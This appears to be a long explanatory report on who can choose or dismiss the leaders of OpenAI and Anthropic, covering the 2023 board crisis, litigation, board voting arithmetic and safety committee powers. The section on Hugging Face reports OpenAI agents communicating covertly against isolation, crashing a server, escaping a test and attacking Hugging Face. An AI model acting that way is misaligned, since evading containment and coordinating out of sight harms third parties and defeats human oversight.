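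The directors next offered the job to Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, and to Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Both declined, as Clark and Mascarenhas reported in *Former GitHub CEO Friedman, Scale AI Founder Wang Declined OpenAI Top Job*. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* gives the order of the approaches. Friedman might have reassured Microsoft, but neither man was a safety researcher.

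Shear accepted the job. He had sold Twitch to Amazon for nearly $1 billion in 2014 and had left the company earlier in 2023. He had also said publicly that AI development should slow down, and had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 50%. "I felt that I had a duty to help if I could," he wrote in a statement quoted by Good Morning America. He said that he had asked about the board's reasons before accepting, that they did not include any specific disagreement about safety, and that he wouldn't have taken the job if the directors had opposed selling OpenAI's models.

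The directors never published their criteria, so we can only infer them from the people they approached. All five had run a company or a large part of one. Amodei and Shear were known for worrying about AI's dangers, while Friedman and Wang were better known for building businesses. Only Murati and Amodei had led the development of a frontier model. The directors probably cared about caution, since they ended up with Shear, but by Sunday night a willingness to start immediately may have mattered most.

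Shear didn't give the directors the support they needed either. He called the handling of Altman's removal very bad and promised an independent investigation. Then he threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. A conscientious person could reasonably ask for this, but it is a bad sign that he had to ask after taking the job. He was "deeply pleased" when Altman returned, according to Taylor's *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement* (2023).

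A normal search for a chief executive takes months and begins before the old one leaves. OpenAI's directors couldn't easily have searched in advance, because any candidate they called might have told Altman. Their best chance was to get a firm commitment from Murati, who already knew of their plan.

### Where the staff's power came from

A board can dismiss its chief executive, but it can't make other employees stay. At most companies this hardly matters, because employees angry about a dismissal would have to find new jobs one at a time. But OpenAI's employees could move together to Microsoft, which had most of what they needed to continue their work.

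Nadella testified that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had built its supercomputers and held a licence to its technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had reportedly finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella testified that he was worried about staff leaving en masse and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk, Courthouse News reported. He was protecting Microsoft's investment, but his offer also made it much safer for OpenAI's staff to threaten to quit.

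The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would have made many employees rich, and the dismissal put it in doubt. Nobody knows how many people signed the letter for this reason. Sutskever said he wasn't worried about losing his own shares, though his lawyer wouldn't let him say what they were worth.

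Even an employee with no opinion of Altman had a reason to sign. Suppose she owns shares worth $1 million. If her colleagues stay, the shares will probably keep their value, and she can stay too. If most of them leave, the shares will soon be worth very little, and she would be better off going to Microsoft with everyone else. Once several hundred people have signed, she has to assume that most will leave. Signing also has no downside for her, while being one of the few to refuse could be awkward if Altman came back. So the letter is good evidence of what the staff thought their colleagues would do, but weaker evidence that nearly all of them trusted Altman.

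The directors did little to change anyone's mind. Nadella never got "a specific answer" about why they had dismissed Altman, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. He called the episode "amateur city". The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect their sources, since much of the memo came from Murati, who still worked at OpenAI. But their silence meant the staff heard mainly Altman's side.

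One attempt to explain the dismissal made things worse. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. Her answer is defensible, since the directors were there to protect the mission. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think the situation was anything like that. To employees with jobs and shares to lose, her answer sounded as if the board didn't care what happened to them.

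### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. They found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI put Altman back on the board the day it published the summary.

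OpenAI emphasised the lawyers' finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. A board doesn't need such conduct to dismiss a chief executive, and the lawyers agreed that the directors had the power to dismiss him. The finding therefore means only that a different board could reasonably have kept him. It doesn't establish whether he told the directors the truth.

The summary was a few paragraphs long, and OpenAI didn't publish the evidence behind it. According to Robertson and colleagues, Zilis, one of the three directors who had left earlier in 2023, testified that her greatest concern was that the firm didn't tell the public what had really happened. Musk is the father of her children, so she isn't neutral, but people with no connection to him can make the same complaint. Sutskever had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, though he said he was too far removed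 from the investigation to judge it.

### What witnesses said under oath

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He regretted what he called misunderstandings and said he came back because he cared about the mission and the people.

Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. One of her examples was the release of ChatGPT, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter. This didn't surprise her because by then she was used to the board not being well informed. Zilis was also upset that the board had no warning of the release. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

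Two of these witnesses, Toner and McCauley, lost their seats when Altman returned, so they have a reason to defend their decision to dismiss him. But Murati, who had wanted him back, also stood by her criticisms. She said that Altman had undermined her, and that after his return he still avoided controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI's lawyer challenged the memo itself more successfully. The memo cited an episode in which Altman allegedly misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a review by the company's safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had heard the story from Murati and believed her. He hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and didn't recall any director suggesting that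 they interview the people the memo named. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

This seriously weakens the directors' case but does not defeat it. Toner and McCauley had seen some of the behaviour themselves, and nobody has shown that Murati's screenshots were false. Still, a few days of interviews would have made the case much stronger or revealed which parts of it were wrong.

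Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on non-profits, and Musk paid him $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a non-profit board's most important jobs, and that the board may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and lied about it. Schizer thought a board could not accept that from a chief executive, even if the model turned out to be safe.

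### Musk asks a court to remove Altman

According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, which the board had failed to do. He also sought Brockman's removal from his leadership post, tens of billions of dollars in damages, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional for-profit company. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity and used it to enrich insiders. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor to his own AI company.

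In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Altman kept his job, and OpenAI could fairly call it a victory. But the jury did not decide whether Musk's claims were true, or whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023. It might not have had to decide the question about Altman even if Musk had sued in time, because his case was mainly about what had happened to the charity.

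### Could the directors have won?

Perhaps the directors were right to dismiss Altman but did it badly. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". The directors could have interviewed the witnesses, given Nadella a proper explanation, and asked Murati to promise in writing to support them. They could also have published two or three documented examples of what they meant by a lack of candour.

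The case of Market Basket, an American supermarket chain, partly supports this reading. When its board dismissed a popular chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014, workers walked out and customers stayed away. Within about two months he was back in charge, under a deal for him and his sisters to buy out the rival side of the family. In May 2025, after he had fallen out with the sisters, who by then held most of the shares, the board suspended him and had lawyers investigate. It dismissed him that September, and this time the stores kept running. The slower process may have helped, although the shop workers also had no company offering to hire them all, as Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff.

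Others think the dismissal would have failed however well the board prepared. More preparation would have increased the risk that Altman found out, and Sutskever was convinced that Altman would then stop the dismissal. Anthropic's founders had reportedly gone to the board to try to push Altman out before they left OpenAI, and had failed. A better explanation of the dismissal would not have removed the threat to the share sale or Microsoft's reasons for backing Altman. Sutskever now expects that whoever runs the most advanced AI will be very good at acquiring power, and that picking one will be like "choosing between different politicians".

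The directors still had some power. Altman couldn't return until they agreed, and they got him to accept an investigation, give up his board seat for a while and leave D'Angelo in place. We also don't know whether the 750 people who signed the letter would have moved to Microsoft, which is a much bigger step than signing. If the directors had been able to hold on for another week with a chief executive who supported the dismissal, they might have got better terms or even kept Altman out.

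Altman's supporters think the dismissal was a mistake and the board was right to reverse it. They can point to the untested memo, WilmerHale's finding and the company's enormous growth since. The growth is weak evidence, because a chief executive can make a company very valuable while misleading its board. Sutskever and Murati changed their minds, but neither said they had come to trust Altman. Sutskever told the court he had reversed himself because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said. Murati was also afraid that the company would fall apart.

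Reinstating Altman could have been right even if dismissing him was too. The board had first been choosing between Altman and a better leader, but by Monday keeping him out might have left the company with almost no staff. A director who still thought he was dishonest could reasonably have voted to take him back.

The directors had enough reason to want a new chief executive, but they had checked too little of their evidence and had hardly planned beyond the announcement. Better preparation, such as securing a successor in advance, would probably have improved their chances, but not enough to make success likely. It was much too late to reduce Microsoft's leverage, because its licence and supercomputers came from contracts that OpenAI had signed years earlier, when it needed the money.

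## Does OpenAI's foundation now decide who leads the company?

OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can decide who leads the company, but only indirectly. In 2023, its board ran the business directly and could dismiss Altman itself. Since October 28, 2025, the operating company, OpenAI Group, has had its own board, which chooses the chief executive. The Foundation appoints that board's directors, and almost all of them, including Altman, also sit on the Foundation's board.

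### The deal with California and Delaware

OpenAI first proposed a different structure in December 2024, in which a public benefit corporation would run the business and a separate non-profit would give money to causes such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, objected to losing the non-profit's oversight. Delaware's attorney general had a particular reason to get involved, because she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after both states pressed it to.

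The main terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N. As long as it keeps these shares, only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

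Neither state's terms let the Foundation appoint or dismiss the chief executive directly. If its directors want a new one, they have to persuade OpenAI Group's board or change who sits on it.

The attorneys general can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. In principle, those duties include removing OpenAI Group directors who undermine the mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who had campaigned against the original plan. As a large shareholder, the Foundation could also sue OpenAI Group's directors for failing to balance profit and mission properly, though most of them are also Foundation directors.

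### Other shareholders can remove directors but not choose them

The memorandum gives the Foundation sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but not sole power to remove them. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's power as sole for both appointments and removals.

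This power would be hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If the Foundation voted against a removal, its opponents would need about nine-tenths of the other shares, which would be impossible without Microsoft's support.

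Even if investors succeeded in voting out directors, they could remove only three of OpenAI Group's nine in a year, and the Foundation would appoint the replacements. So investors could punish directors who dismissed a popular chief executive, but they couldn't use their votes to bring that person back.

The threat of removal could still matter, because a director who wants to keep the seat has some reason not to upset the largest shareholders. Investors also have plenty of informal influence, as in 2023, when Microsoft got the outcome it wanted without a vote on the board.

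### Dismissing the chief executive, vote by vote

The table lists the directors of both boards as of late October 2026. Kolter and Christiano can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as observers but cannot vote.

| Director | Background | Foundation | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Runs Sierra, an AI customer-service company | Vote | Vote |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Vote | Vote |
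| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Vote | Vote |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Vote | Vote |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; led US Cyber Command | Vote | Vote |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Vote | Vote |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Vote | Vote |
| David Vélez | Founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Vote | Vote |
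| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an American bank | Vote | Vote |
| Zico Kolter | Machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | Vote | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Vote | Observer |

The simplest way to dismiss Altman would be a vote of OpenAI Group's board, which would then choose his successor. If all nine directors took part, five votes would be enough. Altman would presumably have to stay out of a vote on his own job, but a majority of the other eight is also five.

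If only four of OpenAI Group's nine directors wanted Altman gone, they could take the matter to the Foundation's board, where they would have four of the 11 votes. Kolter and Christiano's support would give them six, a majority. The Foundation could then replace one of the OpenAI Group directors who had voted to keep Altman with someone who would vote to remove him. A second vote of OpenAI Group's board would go five to four against him.

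With only three supporters on OpenAI Group's board, the plan would fail, because Kolter and Christiano would bring the total to five of the Foundation's 11 votes. The Foundation's power to remove directors therefore makes a difference only when exactly four of the nine Group directors want a new chief executive. In August 2026, before Christiano joined, it made no difference even in that case, because four directors and Kolter could only have tied the vote, five to five.

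These counts assume that a simple majority decides, as it does by default under Delaware law. OpenAI's bylaws could require more.

It would also be harder to surprise Altman than it was in 2023. Four directors signed the papers then, but OpenAI Group's directors can normally act in writing only if all of them sign, and Altman is one of them. His opponents would have to call a meeting or first get the Foundation to remove him from the board. If they won, the staff could threaten to leave again, and no agreement with a state attorney general can prevent that.

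### Nine people with two jobs

Any majority of the Foundation's board must include at least four people who also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and ensures that the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who see the company's plans and accounts should also be better at judging its chief executive than outsiders who meet a few times a year and, like the 2023 board, learn about important decisions late.

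But directors can be well informed without a vote at OpenAI Group. Under the memorandum, Kolter receives everything that OpenAI Group's board regularly sees, plus any other information the board gets about safety and security.

The two jobs also come with different duties. A Foundation director must serve the mission, while an OpenAI Group director normally has to balance it against shareholders' returns. The attorneys general obtained an exception for safety and security issues, on which OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission.

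OpenAI hasn't explained publicly when choosing a chief executive counts as a safety issue. Dismissing someone for hiding dangerous test results would probably count, while dismissing someone for weak sales would not. The 2023 dismissal falls in between, since WilmerHale attributed it to lost trust and not to product safety. If today's OpenAI Group board faced the same facts, its lawyers might well tell the directors to weigh investors' losses too. The same people could then have to disregard those losses at a Foundation meeting.

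Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on keeping the two sets of duties separate. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers.

Some directors have other business with OpenAI. D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the agreements. Altman and Brockman also hold Cerebras shares. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies. These connections give several directors more to lose from a quarrel with management than an ordinary charity trustee would have, though they don't prove that anyone has voted badly.

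The Foundation has a lot of money at stake. Press reports in 2023 put its predecessor's share of the business at about 2%, plus a right to any profits above a cap. By September 2026, the Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion. If dismissing a chief executive made OpenAI Group's shares fall by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, or twenty times the minimum it planned to spend in a year. It will also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. These sums could give a director who cared only about curing diseases a good reason to keep a chief executive whom investors like.

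Critics explain the Foundation's powers more cynically. Not For Private Gain argued that if the Foundation's directors are mainly loyal to the company, their power to choose OpenAI Group's board mostly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The statement cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers while trying to fend off a takeover by Musk. A power adopted partly for defence can still serve the mission, but a board that investors can't easily replace and that chooses its own successors needs some other check, which here is mainly two state officials.

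Transformer described the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman. Outsiders can't easily test this, since boards don't publish their deliberations. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss him in 2023, only D'Angelo is still on the board.

### What the safety committee can stop

The Foundation can overrule the chief executive more directly than by replacing him. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks before releasing it, or halt the release, even if the model passes the company's own tests. Under the memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group would also give the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Kolter, can't sit on OpenAI Group's board.

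The committee had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Altman had left it the year before. Kolter told O'Brien that its job covered everything from cyberattacks and biological weapons to chatbots' effects on people's mental health. He wouldn't say whether it had ever delayed a model, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also caused delays. He said that nobody had pushed back.

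This is probably the best public evidence that the Foundation restrains management at all. The committee has used its power, which is the test Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed. Still, Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. He also said it "requested" delays, which is weaker than requiring them. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management could easily accept. We will learn more when they disagree about a release that matters a lot to the business.

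The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the committee had any say over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. California's attorney general should have a copy of the contract, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to provide one.

A veto over releases doesn't let the committee choose who makes the other decisions. If the committee blocks a model, the chief executive still controls the staff who will fix the model and much of the evidence the committee will see next time.

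### What the committee knew before Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face began with decisions that no board would normally see. By May 12, 2026, OpenAI's agents had started communicating through an improvised message board, although the company's software was supposed to keep them apart. Some staff noticed that month but didn't understand what it meant. On June 27, employees linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then got out again and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

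Not For Private Gain compiled this sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about any of it at the time. It seems more likely that it didn't, since even the staff closest to the problem hadn't understood it. In that case, the committee's information depends on what managers think is worth passing on. If the committee did know, it let the testing continue.

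The power to halt a release did not help here, because the models caused the damage during testing. The committee's approval right might cover the decision to resume a risky test, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the contract. Even if it does, someone has to bring the decision to the committee, or the committee needs its own people watching for such decisions.

The Foundation doesn't seem to have staff who help oversee OpenAI Group. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it employed any, although it had hired people to give money away. At the trial, Taylor called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This fairly describes who does the research, but coming from the chair of both boards, it also suggests that the Foundation expects to rely on the company it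 is supposed to check.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. That is an appropriate job for it, except that one open question is what the committee itself knew. An outsider is better placed to answer that, and California's attorney general has opened his own investigation.

### Two bankers and an alignment researcher

OpenAI announced two new directors, Vélez and Vince, on July 21, 2026, the same day it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Vélez founded Nubank, and Vince is chair and chief executive of BNY, a bank more than 240 years old. Taylor praised them for using technology to reshape financial services and said their experience would be valuable as OpenAI served more people and businesses. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) called the appointments the clearest sign so far that the company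 was preparing to go public.

The chief executives of Nubank and BNY may also be useful for safety. Heads of large banks are used to supervisors, internal auditors and risk officers who can say no, and few people in AI have worked with any of these. The research on bank boards is less encouraging, since more financial expertise tended to go with more risk. Critics objected that both banks are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, which could make it awkward for their chief executives to challenge Altman.

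Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9 was very different. Few people have stronger credentials in technical safety. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government.

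Taylor said that Christiano's judgment would strengthen the board's oversight. The OpenAI Foundation described him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are good enough, and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% within a year. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

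The *OpenAI Report Card* suggested that OpenAI had appointed Christiano for publicity during an uproar over its safety record. The timing fits, but this doesn't make him a bad choice. He is the kind of director Not For Private Gain had asked for in November 2025, a new one with relevant expertise who sits only on the Foundation's board. He is also still a government adviser, and to avoid a conflict of interest he will recuse himself in that role from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI, so the government loses some of its best expertise on these matters.

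The bankers have a vote on the board that chooses the chief executive, but Christiano doesn't, because he was kept independent of the company, as critics wanted. As a result, the two people on the Foundation's board with the most technical knowledge of AI safety can only watch when OpenAI Group's directors vote on who should run the company, unless the other directors are so closely divided that the Foundation's votes can decide the outcome.

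Christiano and Kolter have more influence on the safety committee. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, the model OpenAI launched in early September. If nobody has left the committee, it now has five members, three of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Supporters of the arrangement can reasonably hope that the other three committee members will defer to the two experts on technical questions.

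### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to arrange for "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Whether Christiano counts depends on what "current" means. If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he doesn't, and one of the people then on both boards should have given up the seat at OpenAI Group. OpenAI seems to have understood it that way at first. In its description of the structure, it promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. But "current" could also mean anyone on the board when the deadline arrived.

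Delaware asked only for two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano clearly meets that condition. Even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that he met California's, though "just barely". A stricter attorney general could insist on the other reading, but that would change little. If an existing director had left OpenAI Group's board instead, the Foundation would have had ten directors, eight of them on both boards, and dismissing the chief executive would still have required four of those eight.

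The OpenAI Foundation had no chief executive of its own in early September 2026, more than ten months after the restructuring, and the recent news on its website listed no appointment as of October 1. This may be the more important gap. The memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to have a chief executive, but a full-time one could hire staff for the safety committee, ask OpenAI Group for documents, and prepare for when the directors need a successor to Altman. Critics want someone as chief executive who understands AI safety and is independent of OpenAI Group, and say Altman should be ineligible.

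OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It hadn't published one by early September, and the latest announcements on OpenAI's *Recent news* page in early November didn't include one. The memorandum sets no exact date, but a year had passed by October 28, so the report is late by any ordinary reading if OpenAI still hasn't published it. A good report would explain how often the committee has intervened, what resources it has, and when it learned about the events that led to the Hugging Face attack.

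### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI may list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's powers when that happens. Those powers come with the Class N shares, not the size of its investment, so the Foundation could own 5% of OpenAI Group and still appoint the whole board. Public investors recently accepted a similar arrangement at Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

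A listing would make the Foundation's directors easier to remove, though, because new shares would dilute its stake. If that stake fell from 26% to 10%, opponents would need about three-quarters of the other shares to remove one of its directors, instead of nine-tenths. That would still be hard to get, especially at a listed company, where many small shareholders never vote.

The Foundation could also agree to give up some of its rights. Underwriters might tell OpenAI that investors would pay more for shares that came with the right to elect a few directors. The Foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the board. The memorandum gives him no veto, though he could sue if he thought the Foundation's directors were betraying the mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers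 and the safety committee's contract would both remain in force after a listing. Without a binding promise, the decision would rest with the Foundation's 11 directors, nine of whom are also directors of the company selling the shares.

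## Who can choose or dismiss Anthropic's leaders?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave the buyers little say over who runs it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and seven co-founders control the vote for the other three. The board chooses the chief executive, so in principle the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei even if every co-founder objected, though one of those four seats was empty for months in 2026, and Anthropic's employees may be able to overturn some of the trust's decisions.

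### Who elects each director

Anthropic has five classes of share, three of which have no economic value. The trust holds the only Class T share, which gives it the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Founder LLC, the company through which the co-founders vote together, holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which let them vote "only on certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's filing.

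Investors hold the other two classes. Class A shares, which trade on the stock market, have one vote each. Class N shares have the same claim on profits but normally no vote, and most of them belong to Anthropic's business partners. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), but neither can use those shares to vote for directors.

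Class A shareholders also have little power to choose or dismiss Anthropic's leaders. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the trust's seats. According to the filing, which Lichtenberg quotes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

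The table shows the board in early October 2026, as described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by loops on the forum LessWrong. The last column shows who has elected each seat since the listing.

| Director | Background | Elected before the listing by | Elected now by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common shareholders | General vote, which Founder LLC controls |
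| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Anthropic's president | Common shareholders | General vote, which Founder LLC controls |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist | Preferred shareholders | General vote, which Founder LLC controls |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug company Novartis | The trust | The trust |
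| Empty in early October | | The trust | The trust |

The listing gave the founders control of Razavi's board seat. Investors who held preferred shares used to choose who filled it, but Founder LLC can now outvote everyone else on that choice.

The trust's power has grown in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, under which the trust elected one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026. Zinner adds that one of those four seats needs additional approval. If the founders or the directors they elect could refuse that approval, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats by itself.

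### Counting the votes

The trustees can't dismiss a chief executive themselves. According to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). They have to work through the directors they elect. If those directors won't do what the trustees think is right, the trustees can generally remove them and elect others.

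The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. If they also elect directors by majority vote, three people could replace a majority of Anthropic's board, and the new directors could replace its chief executive.

Under Delaware's default rule, a board can act if directors holding more than half of its seats attend a meeting and a majority of those present vote in favor. The table applies this rule to a vote on dismissing Dario Amodei, though Anthropic's bylaws could set a different rule.

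| Trust seats filled | Who leaves the meeting | Votes needed | Could the trust's directors do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Nobody | 4 of 7 | Yes |
| Four | Dario Amodei | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Four | Both Amodeis | 3 of 5 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| Three | Nobody | 4 of 6 | No, the vote would be tied |
| Three | Dario Amodei | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Three | Both Amodeis | 3 of 4 | Yes |

Whether Amodei can vote on his own job matters only when a board seat the trust fills is empty or one of the directors it chose disagrees with the others. Delaware's corporation statute doesn't forbid him to vote. Most chief executives would abstain, partly because courts are less willing to defer to a decision when a director had a personal interest in it. But the rule against self-interest is much weaker than people might expect for a decision this important.

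An empty seat would also let Amodei's supporters block a dismissal by not attending the board meeting. A seven-seat board needs at least four directors for a valid meeting, so if the Amodeis and Razavi all stayed away, the trust's three directors couldn't act until the trust elected a fourth.

Before the listing, the chief executive could also break ties on the board, unless he had a conflict of interest. It is unclear whether this rule survived. It would make little difference in a vote to dismiss Amodei, because he would have a conflict and a tied motion fails anyway. It would matter more in ordinary business, where Amodei could use his tie-breaking vote to pass a plan that the trust's three directors opposed and the other three supported.

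Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had appointed, left the board in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7. The trust therefore lacked a board majority for at least four months, while Anthropic was preparing its listing and the founders' new voting share. There may have been a good reason, such as the difficulty of finding a qualified director with no conflict of interest. But the trust's main power is electing a majority of the board, and it left that power partly unused at an important time.

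Dismissing Dario Amodei as chief executive wouldn't remove him from the board, because the trust doesn't fill his seat. Unless Founder LLC replaced him as a director, the new chief executive would answer to a board that included Amodei and was chaired by his sister.

The co-founders can't dismiss Dario Amodei on their own. If the other five turned against the Amodeis, they could use Founder LLC's votes to replace all three directors whom the general vote elects. But those directors would have only three of the board's seven votes, so at least one of the trust's directors would also have to agree.

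### When the founders disagree

Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, another early leader, isn't among them, though Anthropic says "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026).

Founder LLC's members vote as a block if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the LLC's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Ordinary investors therefore have real power at Anthropic only when no majority of the founders agrees. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of Class A votes are against it. Then 60% of Founder LLC's votes also go against it, and the proposal fails.

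Dario Amodei would have some extra influence in such a dispute. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given him irrevocable authority to vote them, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Those votes don't matter while the founders are united, since their special share already gives them a majority.

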